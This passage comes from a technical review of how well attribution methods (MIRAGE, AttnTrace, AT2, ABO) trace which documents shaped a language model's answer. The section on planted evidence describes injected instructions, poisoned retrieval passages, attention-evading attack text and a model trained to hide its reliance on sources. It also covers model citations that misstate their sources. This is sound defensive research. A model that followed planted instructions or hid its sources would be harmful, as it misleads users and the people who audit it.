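Suppose an answer has five tokens with divergences of 0.1, 0, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1. The mean is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 1.16, so the threshold is 1.84 and only the fourth token passes. If every divergence were a hundred times smaller, the threshold would be 0.018, and the fourth token would still pass with 0.03. MIRAGE would then cite a source for the answer, even though a divergence of 0.03 means that the documents barely changed the prediction and the model could have given the answer without them.

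The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If a model copies nearly the whole answer from a document, the divergences might be 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0. Their mean is 2.4 and their standard deviation 1.2, so the threshold is 3.6 and no token passes. MIRAGE would cite nothing for an answer that depends almost entirely on the document.

An absolute minimum would prevent the first error. For their removal method, ARC-JSD, Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as having little evidence if the predictions shift by less than 0.02 bits whichever sentence is removed. MIRAGE could use a similar cut-off on its divergences, and its calibrated threshold already works this way. Trinh and colleagues studied how attribution scores change when a model already knows the content, but they didn't test MIRAGE.

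### Agreement with human labels

The first evaluation used XOR-AttriQA, a set of factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. A small multilingual model had answered them from retrieved documents, and people had labelled whether each document supports the answer. Qi and colleagues needed the model to reproduce the labelled answer on its own, but the original order of the documents was lost. They shuffled the documents up to 200 times per question until the answer matched, and kept the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples for which it did.

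They compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The table gives the percentage of labels on which each method matched people's judgments, with the top-5% rule applied to MIRAGE.

| Method | Bengali | Finnish | Japanese | Russian | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33.8 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
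| Entailment, translated into English | 82.6 | 83.7 | 90.5 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 81.7 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| MIRAGE, calibrated | 84.4 | 83.0 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 86.7 |

MIRAGE used neither labels nor translation and came within a point of the entailment model with translation. Calibrating MIRAGE on 142 labelled examples put it 2.5 points ahead. The untranslated entailment model did badly in Bengali and Telugu because its training was mainly in English, whereas MIRAGE relies on the model that wrote the answer, which handles these languages. The top-three rule lowered MIRAGE's averages to 79.0% uncalibrated and 84.8% calibrated. Percentage cutoffs between 3% and 20% gave results similar to 5%.

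On all 4,720 examples, calibrated MIRAGE matched human judgments 86.9% of the time. Entailment models trained for this dataset did better. One fine-tuned on a million examples reached 92.2%, and Google's much larger PaLM 2, fine-tuned on only 250, reached 94.1%. A company that wants to know whether a document supports an answer would do better with a specialised checker, if one exists for its languages.

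On the full set, Qi and colleagues paired each answer with one document at a time and used only the first half of MIRAGE, which measures how much the prediction shifts when the document is present. This removal test uses no contrastive saliency, but it agreed with human annotators about as often as the complete method did on the smaller set. The comparison is rough because the examples differ, but much of MIRAGE's agreement with human labels may come from the part that runs the model without the documents.

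### Comparison with the model's own citations

The second evaluation used ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, each with five retrieved documents. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr β and LLaMA 2 Chat, wrote long answers with citations. Qi and colleagues deleted the citations, used MIRAGE to produce new ones for the same text, and compared the two sets using TRUE to judge support. Recall measures how often the cited documents together support a sentence, and precision falls when a citation adds nothing to that support.

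| Model | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr β | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr β | MIRAGE, top 3 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr β | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 3 | 21.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE did clearly better on Zephyr but only slightly better on LLaMA 2, where its citations were much less precise. Most of the gain was in recall, probably mainly because the models often cited nothing. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and LLaMA 2 left 62.4%, and these sentences score zero for both precision and recall.

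Newer models omit fewer citations. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each cited a source for at least 89% of the factual claims examined. The questions were simpler and the prompts included worked examples, but MIRAGE's lead over self-citation would probably still be smaller with a current model.

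MIRAGE also worked better when models were instructed to cite, although it does not use the citations. When Qi and colleagues removed the instruction and had the models write new answers, MIRAGE's F1 score fell from 45.6 to 34.1 on Zephyr and from 27.6 to 20.6 on LLaMA 2. They suggest that models keep closer to the documents when told to cite them. Answers written without the instruction were more often correct and more fluent, so developers may have to accept worse answers to make attribution easier.

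Sentence length mattered too. Both methods did worse on short sentences, and self-citation was better on those of up to ten tokens.

### The alarm code

Qi and colleagues examined cases where MIRAGE and self-citation disagreed. In one case, the question was how a library book's bar code sets off an alarm if nobody has checked the book out. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited the third document, which is about security systems and explains how to stop a siren after setting it off by accident. MIRAGE cited no document for this sentence. The entailment model agreed with Zephyr that the third document supports it, presumably because the document and the sentence share so many words.

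With a different random seed, Zephyr wrote that a person can cancel the alarm by giving a password at the keypad. The document does support this version, and MIRAGE cited it, although Zephyr itself did not. Qi and colleagues count both cases as successes for MIRAGE because stopping an alarm differs from preventing one.

That is right about support, but the first case looks different if the aim is to measure influence. A question about library books gives a model little reason to mention a keypad, so the idea probably came from the third document, which the model then misread. If so, the document influenced the sentence without supporting it, and MIRAGE should have cited it. MIRAGE may have cited nothing only because other tokens in the answer had shifted more, which raised the threshold. Removing the third document and rescoring the sentence would show whether the document influenced it,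 but the paper reports no such test.

The reverse happened with a question about why airlines sell more seats than they have. Zephyr's answer mentioned a report from the website Science ABC, and MIRAGE cited two documents with that name in their titles, although only one contained the facts in the sentence. The entailment model counts the other citation as an error. But Qi and colleagues point out that both titles may well have made the name more likely, so the citation could correctly identify a document that influenced the answer.

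These examples show that the evaluation's main problem is a mismatch with MIRAGE's goal. MIRAGE aims to identify the documents that influenced an answer, but both benchmarks score it on whether the documents support the answer. A method could therefore score higher by checking support better, even if it measured influence less accurately. Qi and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the most faithful method, and they call using an entailment model as judge far from ideal.

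The best evidence from removing passages is still the test by Ding and colleagues. Removing the passage that contrastive saliency ranked first had almost as much effect as removing the most influential passage. But they had already chosen words that depended on the context, and finding those words is the task of MIRAGE's first half.

### The number of backward passes

MIRAGE needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each selected answer token. The second forward pass is short because it contains no documents, and it also supplies the alternative tokens for step 5. The backward passes therefore dominate. If each takes as much computation as two forward passes, the total for k selected tokens is at most

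$$2 + 2k$$

forward passes. An answer with three selected tokens needs about 8. At 15 selected tokens MIRAGE needs 32, as many as ContextCite, and a 150-token answer reaches that point if one token in ten passes the threshold. MIRAGE is therefore cheap for short factual answers but has no clear advantage for long ones. It also needs the memory that any backward pass over a long context requires.

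Li and colleagues give a much higher estimate of the computation required. Their estimate grows with the number of sentences in the context and comes to about 376 forward passes for the average MuSiQue context of 94 sentences. Qi and colleagues' formula gives only about 22 for an answer with ten selected tokens. The higher estimate seems too pessimistic for short answers, because the number of backward passes depends on the answer, not on the number of sentences in the context.

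Qi and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation. The first replaces the gradients with a method that needs only forward passes, such as attention rollout, although rollout did poorly in the ContextCite tests. The second runs the finished answer through a smaller model and uses that model to attribute it. But the smaller model may have learned different facts, so its predictions could shift at different tokens.

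### Later tests and uses

The original experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues later ran MIRAGE as a baseline on Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each answer, they checked whether the top-ranked sentence was one that the dataset marks as evidence. Their own method, ARC-JSD, beat MIRAGE and the other baselines, improving accuracy by about 10.7% on average.

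This comparison has two limits. First, MIRAGE scores tokens, so Li and colleagues had to combine its scores within each sentence, which may favour long sentences. Second, the marked evidence again measures support. Li and colleagues class MIRAGE as a corroborative method, one that looks for support, in contrast to their own. That label fits how Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE better than how it works, because its scores come from the model's own predictions and gradients.

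Abbas and colleagues tested a signal very close to the first half of MIRAGE, though they didn't run MIRAGE itself. They replaced a value in the documents, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have answered from memory. They then checked which signals could distinguish claims made from memory from claims that followed the documents. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the documents gave an average AUROC of 0.79 over six models. Measuring the shift over the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, and entailment gave 0.51, about the same as guessing.

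These results support MIRAGE's choice to look for shifts at single tokens, but Abbas and colleagues knew which token to examine. When they had to scan every number in the answer with Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The signal was also weaker, at 0.65, for claims this model could have made without the documents. They conclude that the shift measures what the model knew beforehand rather than its use of the documents. MIRAGE's gradients might add information about that use, since Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities.

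Later papers have used MIRAGE without testing it further. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2025), written by three of MIRAGE's four authors, applies it to questions and documents in different languages. From accuracy and attribution together, the paper concludes that irrelevant passages in any language harm answers, and slightly more when they are in the language of the question. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) presents MIRAGE as a way to check that a model isn't right for the wrong reasons. MIRAGE's published scores for agreement with human labels and entailment models don't measure whether the cited documents influenced the answer, which this check depends on.

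## Tests with planted evidence in long contexts

To test an attribution method with planted evidence, researchers insert a text that leads the model to an answer it wouldn't otherwise give, then check whether the method can find that text among thousands of words of other material. Because they planted the text, they know which passage led to the answer. Without planted evidence, they can only estimate this with ablations or rely on human judgments of which passages support the answer.

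### Planted instructions and false passages

*AttnTrace* uses two versions of this test. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong answer to each question about a long document, and the researchers inserted an instruction to give that answer into the document at five random places. The documents averaged about 11,000 words for MuSiQue and 18,000 for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The researchers cut each document into 100-word passages and counted a passage as planted if it contained any part of the instruction.

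In the other version, the researchers added five false passages per question to a database, each written to produce the same wrong answer, and the model answered each question from 50 retrieved passages. Each method selected the five passages it ranked as contributing most to the answer. Precision is the share of those five that contain planted text.

The comparison includes single-passage scoring, which gives the model one passage as its whole context and measures the probability of the answer. It also includes *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a faster search built on removal methods and designed for long contexts. To find the top 5 of 200 passages, TracLLM splits them into 10 groups of 20, scores each group, keeps the best 5 and cuts those in half. It repeats the scoring, selection and halving until each group holds a single passage.

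The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with planted instructions on MuSiQue and false passages on HotpotQA. Average attention is the average per token of a passage.

| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, seconds | HotpotQA, precision | HotpotQA, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
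| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Single-passage scoring | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Random guessing would score about 0.05 on MuSiQue and 0.10 on HotpotQA, so the gradient method was close to useless on the long documents. This version of the method sums the norms of a passage's token gradients. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results to noise, though saturation from the repeated text may also contribute.

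ContextCite's times seem longer than necessary. Leave-one-out works out to about 1.7 seconds per run on MuSiQue. At that speed, ContextCite's 410 seconds would allow well over 200 runs, so the test probably used far more than the 32 ablations that ContextCite needed in its original evaluation.

### When either of two passages is enough

Leave-one-out took over three minutes per answer on MuSiQue and still missed most of the planted text. The planted instruction appears five times, and leave-one-out fails on repeated text.

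An example with two copies of the evidence shows how other methods compare. Suppose passages P and Q both state that a museum opens at noon, and R is an unrelated passage at the end of the prompt. The model writes "noon" with a probability of 0.90 if the prompt contains P, Q or both, and 0.01 if it contains neither. Removing only R lowers the probability to 0.89 because it slightly disturbs the prompt.

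For average attention, suppose the model has two heads. One attends to opening times, putting 0.90 of its attention on P when Q is absent and 0.47 on each when both are present. The other always puts 0.50 on the last passage and the rest on the start of the prompt.

| Passage | Leave-one-out | Single-passage scoring | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Q | 0 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
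| R | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Only single-passage scoring gets this case right. Leave-one-out ranks the unrelated passage, R, first because of a tiny disturbance, and average attention also ranks R first, though narrowly. With only one copy of P, P would have scored 0.45, well above R. With five copies, each would score about 0.10.

Single-passage scoring fails when the answer depends on several passages together. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" likely, so both get low scores. Leave-one-out handles this case well because removing either text leaves the conclusion unsupported.

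TracLLM is designed to cover both cases. It can score groups with Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over many combinations of the other passages. Most of those combinations are uninformative, since the text about Alice and Bob helps only when the text about Bob and Charlie is already present. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest effects, for example the top fifth. It also runs several scoring methods and takes each passage's highest score.

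The zero scores for P and Q correctly measure the effect of removing either passage alone. But they don't help someone investigating a manipulated answer, who needs to find every copy because the answer will change only when all of them are removed.

### A limit on attention to similar passages

*AttnTrace* calls the spread of attention over several sufficient passages dispersion, and proves a bound on it for a single head. Let m be the number of tokens that can lead the model to the answer, q the query vector of the first answer token, and d the length of the key vectors. Let λ be the largest variance of the m tokens' keys in any direction. The highest attention weight on any of these tokens is then at most

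$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\left(-\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2m\lambda / d}\right)}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. All m tokens appear in the denominator of the softmax. If their scores before the softmax differ by at most Δ, each contributes at least e^(−Δ) times as much as the strongest, so the highest weight is at most 1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−Δ)).
2. The gap Δ is at most √(2m) times the standard deviation of the m scores.
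3. That standard deviation is at most ‖q‖ √(λ/d), because the scores are dot products of the keys with q, divided by √d.

If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the bound is 1/m, so five identical tokens can get at most 0.20 each. Copies of an instruction should come close to this case, since the same words in similar surroundings produce similar keys. In one HotpotQA example with ten false passages, the keys of the passages' final tokens formed a cluster.

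The bound weakens quickly when the keys differ. If ‖q‖ √(2λ/d) equals 1, the bound allows a weight of 0.70 for five tokens and 0.96 for fifty, so it no longer implies that each copy gets less attention as more are added. The measurements are better evidence of dispersion, because the highest weight on a planted token fell steadily as the researchers replaced ordinary passages with the same number of false ones to keep the length constant.

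Lower weights alone also don't explain wrong rankings. Within one head, an extra copy adds to the softmax's denominator, which shrinks the weights of all the other tokens by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Averaging that head with others that ignore the content can change the order, as happened with the museum.

### AttnTrace's two repairs

AttnTrace still averages attention over all heads and layers, but it changes which tokens and which passages go into the average. It first averages over only the five highest-weighted tokens in a passage instead of all of them. Suppose five tokens in a 100-token planted passage have weights of 0.010 and the rest have 0.0002, while every token in an ordinary passage has 0.0008. Averaged over all its tokens, the planted passage scores about 0.0007 and ranks below the ordinary passage, which scores 0.0008. Averaging only the top five tokens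 raises the planted passage's score to 0.010 and leaves the ordinary passage's score at 0.0008.

The second repair addresses dispersion. AttnTrace draws 30 random subsamples of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and runs the original answer through the model with each one. If C₁ to C_B are the subsamples, the final score of passage s is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b \,:\, s \in C_b} \ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j \in \text{top}_K(s)} \bar{a}_j^{(b)}$$

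where B is 30, K is 5 and ā is the attention on token j, averaged over heads, layers and answer tokens. With five planted copies, each copy competes with about 1.6 others in a subsample instead of four. With two copies, each has no competitor in about 60% of the subsamples that include it.

The formula divides by the total number of subsamples, not by the number that contain the passage. A passage that happens to appear in 15 subsamples therefore scores two-thirds higher than one that appears in 9, even if both receive the same attention whenever they appear. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove this noise.

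On MuSiQue, performance was best with K between 5 and 10. Using five tokens instead of all of them made more difference with smaller subsamples, and raised precision by 10% when each subsample held a tenth of the passages.

Subsampling makes AttnTrace about ten times slower than average attention, although the runs can happen in parallel. But it reduces memory use because each run processes less text. For a context of 30,000 tokens, AttnTrace needed 39.9 GB and average attention needed 74.8 GB.

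### Did the planted passages cause the answer?

A planted passage might not have caused the answer, so *AttnTrace* also reports how often the model gives the planted answer after the highest-ranked passages are removed. With three copies of the instruction in a MuSiQue document, the model gave the planted answer 77% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced the rate to 1%. For false passages on Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, the rate fell from 49% to 4%. The rate without any planted passages was 6%, so the removal eliminated essentially the whole effect.

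However, the standard test is fairly easy because each planted passage can produce the answer on its own. Single-passage scoring reached 0.94 on MuSiQue in about four seconds. RAGOrigin, which also scores each passage independently, matched AttnTrace's 0.99 on MuSiQue and beat it on HotpotQA, 0.97 to 0.95, in about half the time.

AttnTrace has a clearer advantage when the evidence is spread out. The researchers split instructions into four parts that work only together and put them in different places. AttnTrace's precision on MuSiQue was 0.78, against 0.33 for RAGOrigin. This is a little surprising, because only about 6% of the subsamples that contain one part also contain the other three. The attention on each part apparently remains informative even when the rest of the instruction is missing.

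AttnTrace also ranked the planted text first in every successful attack when an attacker optimised that text to attract little attention while still producing the wrong answer. The test used 50 questions, each with ten ordinary passages. This attacker could change only the text, whereas Pruthi and colleagues trained the model itself to hide what it relied on.

The method also works when one model writes the answers and another supplies the attention weights. Precision was 0.68 when Llama-3.1-8B supplied the weights for GPT-5's answers, compared with 0.69 for Llama's own answers. Neither figure could be much higher with three planted copies and five guesses. An explicit instruction probably attracts attention in most models, so a substitute model may work less well when the evidence is subtler.

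### Finding a password among distractors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged existing methods, including AT2, much more harshly in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025). They used a needle-in-a-haystack test whose prompt contained general instructions, a long unrelated text, a short message hidden in that text, and a question about the message. The message gave the password to an invented place. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they computed a score for every token in the prompt.

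Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that goes to the relevant parts:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of instructions, message and question}}{\text{score of the whole prompt}}$$

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over different positions of the message. A method that gives every token the same score gets 7.5% at 1,000 tokens, so about 75 of the tokens are relevant. The last two columns, calculated from this count, compare the average score of a relevant token with that of a distractor. AtMan perturbs the attention to individual tokens and measures the effect on the output. ABO is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose.

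| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant vs distractor, 1,000 | Relevant vs distractor, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50% | 1.88% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49% | 2.28% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Input times gradient | 12.20% | 1.68% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AtMan | 19.94% | 4.34% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2 | 21.15% | 6.62% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.75% | 18.83% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

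At 4,000 tokens, the gradient methods barely distinguished relevant tokens from distractors, which fits Zhang and colleagues' description of a steep collapse in accuracy on long contexts. The description doesn't fit AT2, whose average score for a relevant token was 3.7 times that for a distractor, slightly more than at 1,000 tokens. AT2's hit ratio still fell by more than two-thirds, because it adds up the scores of all the distractors and there were four times as many of them.

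### A low hit ratio with a perfect ranking

An extreme case makes the problem with the measure clearer. Suppose a method gives 20 needle tokens a score of 1 and 10,000 other tokens a score of 0.02. The hit ratio is

$$\frac{20 \times 1}{20 \times 1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.02} = \frac{20}{220} \approx 9\%$$

By this measure, 91% of the attribution is wrong. But every needle token outranks every other token, so a user who looked at the top 20 tokens would see the whole needle and nothing else. Splitting the text into 100-token passages and adding up the scores in each would give 21.6 for the passage with the needle and 2 for every other passage.

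The same scores, with a hit ratio of 9%, would also do well in a removal test. Suppose each needle token adds the same amount to the answer's logit and the other tokens have no effect. Over random ablations that keep each token with probability one half, the needle tokens contribute a variance of 20 × 0.25 = 5 to the predictions, and the others contribute 10,000 × 0.02² × 0.25 = 1. The correlation between predicted and measured logits is then √(5/6), or 0.91.

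A high hit ratio can also be misleading. The general instructions count as relevant, and they come at the start of the prompt, where attention sinks usually are. A method that put 40% of its total score on the first token would have a hit ratio of at least 40% without finding the password. Counting only the message as relevant would prevent this.

Negative scores also make normalisation difficult. Scores of 3, 2 and −4 add up to 1, which would give the first token a 300% share. AT2 and input-times-gradient can both produce negative scores, but Zhang and colleagues say only that they normalised each method's scores to sum to one.

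Unlike a ranking, the hit ratio reflects how clean a heat map looks. Thousands of faintly highlighted words can hide the few that matter, and AT2's map in the paper has visible scores on common words and punctuation throughout the distractor text. The hit ratio is much less informative about whether the top-ranked passage is the right one.

### Optimising the attention itself

The proposed method, attention bias optimization (ABO), came from an experiment with three contradictory messages, each giving a different password. The model favoured the first password. Zhang and colleagues then added an increasingly large constant to the attention scores of the second message, before the softmax. The probability of the second password rose from about 14% to 40%, and it became the model's answer.

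ABO looks for such constants automatically. It gives each input token i a number αᵢ, adds it to that token's attention score in every head and layer, and adjusts all the numbers to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where y is the answer token and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term rewards extra attention to tokens that make the answer more likely. The second is a penalty meant to keep most of the numbers low. The learned αᵢ is the token's score. Separate numbers for each head and layer made the optimisation unstable and didn't improve the results.

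ABO had the highest hit ratio for every model and length tested. At 10,000 tokens, it reached about 15% on both Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 5 to 6% for AT2.

However, the loss has no minimum, because subtracting the same amount from every αᵢ shrinks the penalty without changing the softmax or the prediction. The scores therefore depend partly on where the optimisation starts and stops. The paper uses random starting values and 50 to 200 steps, and lists variation between runs as a limitation. By the usual rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass, this is equivalent to 150 to 600 forward passes for a single answer token, several times what ContextCite needs for a whole answer.

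ABO finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, but these may not be the tokens the model used. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory and ignores a document that gives the same answer, more attention to the document could still raise the probability of "Berlin", so ABO might give the document a high score. This can't happen in the password test because the model could only have gotten the password from the message.

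A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues depends only on the order of the scores, so it avoids the problems with the hit ratio. They deleted the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly.

| Method | 50% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
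| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

AT2 and ABO were nearly equal when half the tokens were deleted, and the gradient norm was close behind. ABO had a substantial lead only under heavy deletion. ABO therefore seems to rank tokens better than AT2, but AT2's ranking is far better than one would expect from a hit ratio of 5 or 6%.

### Why AT2 looks good in one test and poor in another

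These results are compatible with AT2's success in the removal tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, because the tests ask for different things.

| | AT2's own tests | AttnTrace | Password test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ordinary questions and summaries | Planted instructions and false passages | Copying an invented password |
| Main models | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B | LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B, a 14B Qwen model |
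| Unit | Sentences or tokens | Passages | Tokens |
| Truth | Measured effect of removal | Location of the planted text | Location of the message, instructions and question |
| Measure | LDS and top-5 drop | Precision of the top 5 | Share of the total score |

The definition of a correct attribution matters most when evidence repeats. A method can accurately predict the effect of removing one passage at a time without scoring all five copies highly, but *AttnTrace* counts each missed copy as an error. AT2 learns from ablations that mask half of the tokens at once, which may explain why it found most of the copies on MuSiQue when leave-one-out found few.

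AT2's score below average attention on HotpotQA needs another explanation. AT2 beat average attention on all three datasets with planted instructions, which are unlike its training data, but did worse than average attention on all three with false passages, where the model answers questions from documents much as it did in training. Qwen-2-7B showed the same pattern, except that the two methods tied at 0.79 on HotpotQA. If the cause were that the important heads differ between tasks, as *AttnTrace* suggests, we would expect the opposite pattern. Context length doesn't explain the results either, because AT2 did better on the instruction tests, which had the longer contexts.

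Passage length might explain AT2's results on retrieved passages. AT2 uses sums over a passage's tokens, while this version of average attention uses means. The difference didn't matter with planted instructions, because every passage had 100 words. Retrieved passages vary in length, so AT2 may have favoured long ordinary ones over short false ones, although OmniTrace's learned weights largely avoided this bias. Rerunning AT2 with means instead of sums would show whether length was the cause.

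AT2's scores on the password test are also harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues describe only in general terms how AT2 learns its coefficients. Training on too few or unsuitable examples would lower those scores.

Planted text, such as an instruction in the middle of a meeting transcript or a password to a place that doesn't exist, also stands out from its surroundings more than a relevant sentence in a set of similar reports does. High precision on planted text is good evidence that a method can trace a manipulated answer, but weaker evidence that it can rank the sources of an ordinary one. A more informative comparison would run AttnTrace, AT2 and ABO on the same answers, both planted and ordinary, and measure how much the answer's log-probability falls when each method's top passages are removed together.

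## Checking a model's stated sources

Many systems ask a model to label its statements with their origin, such as "from document 2" or "my inference". Such a label implies which document, if any, influenced the statement, and attribution scores can test that. Whether the document supports the statement needs a separate check.

### Why labels need checking

A model writes a citation as it writes any other text, so the citation may not reflect how the model arrived at the statement. In tests of whether cited passages supported the statements, the models' own citations did worse than MIRAGE's. Yan and colleagues found that the parts of audio clips that models cited mattered less to the answers than the parts OmniTrace selected. Asking for citations can also change the answer. When Yan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni to cite its sources, its accuracy on video questions fell from 72% to 55%.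 Of its 120 audio answers with a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what leads Llama-3.1-8B to add a citation. They asked simple factual questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal vectors from one run into the other and measured how the model's preference shifted between opening a citation and ending the sentence.

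The citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the vector for "Uganda" in the question carried a signal that the document also mentioned Uganda, and copying this vector could restore or break the citation. The vector at the answer word was not among the most decisive. Strengthening the components that favour citing restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers, so citing seems partly separate from answering.

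The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so every document that named the right subject also contained the answer. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether a matching name is enough.

In one case from Khan and Bhuyan's test with planted words, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but its citation moved from an article about him to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Three search agents trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers moved their citations about as often as the model they started from, and one did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

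### Testing one statement

The check has five steps:

1. **Choose the statement.** Take one factual claim and score the words that carry it, such as a name or a date. Leave out the label itself.
2. **Score the passages.** Use a fast method that suits the model, such as AT2, AttnTrace or MIRAGE.
3. **Compare the scores with the label.** If the label is "from document 2", that document should rank at or near the top. If it is "my inference", no single document should both dominate the scores and state the claim.
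4. **Confirm doubtful cases by ablation.** Rescore the statement without the cited passage, without any passages, and with only the cited passage.
5. **Check support separately.** Have a person or an entailment model compare the statement with the cited passages, first one at a time and then together.

Step 4 is necessary because many fast scores, including AT2's, are only relative. The step takes five forward passes, including one on the full context and a control that removes an uncited passage of similar length. Passages that state the same fact have to be removed together.

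The control matters because the result of an edit can mislead without it. In one version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answer cited that passage 79 to 90% of the time, compared with 100% without the planted words, because they had selected passages that were already cited. The high citation rate after the edit was therefore not evidence that the planted words attracted citations.

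A label that comes before the statement, such as "According to document 2", can direct the model's attention to that document, so the document's score may partly reflect the label. Deleting the label and rescoring the statement shows how much difference it makes.

The table lists the main results. "High" means that removing the passage lowers the statement's probability clearly more than removing the control does.

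| Label | Influence | Support | What this suggests | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From document 2 | High for document 2 | Document 2 supports it | The label is probably right | Whether the document is correct |
| From document 2 | Low for every document | Document 2 supports it | The model knew the fact, or several documents repeat it | Which of the two, until all documents are removed |
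| From document 2 | High for document 3 only | Both support it | The citation is useful but names the wrong source | Whether document 2 would have served as a substitute |
| From document 2 | High for document 2 | No document supports it | The model misread the document or took only a word or format from it | Whether the statement is true |
| From document 2 | Low for document 2 | Document 2 doesn't support it | The label is probably wrong | Where the statement came from |
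| My inference | High for two documents | Only the two together support it | The model combined them, so the label fits | Whether it reasoned as it described |
| My inference | High for one document | That document states it | The label hides a source | Whether the model's own knowledge also contributed |
| My inference | Low for every document | No document supports it | The model relied on memory or guessed | Which of the two, and whether it is right |

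None of these results shows that a statement is true. A document can be wrong, and a model can quote it faithfully.

### An answer that combines two passages

Suppose one passage says that Rosa Vega was born in Otavalo and another says that Otavalo is in Ecuador. A model is asked which country Vega was born in. It answers "Ecuador" and cites both passages. The table gives made-up probabilities for three models, with drops in nats. One model needs both passages, one had already learned where Otavalo is, and one had already learned where Vega was born.

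| | Needs both passages | Knew the town | Knew about Vega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with both passages | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability with the birthplace passage only | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability with the town passage only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Probability with neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Drop without the birthplace passage | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Drop without the town passage | 2.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
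| Drop without both | 2.89 | 2.94 | 0.02 |

All three models cite the same two passages, which together support the answer, but only the first model depended on both. A more accurate label would be "document 1 and general knowledge" for the second model and "general knowledge" for the third.

Neither passage supports the answer alone, because one doesn't mention a country and the other doesn't mention Vega. An entailment model that compares the answer with one document at a time would reject both citations, so the support check has to compare the answer with both passages together.

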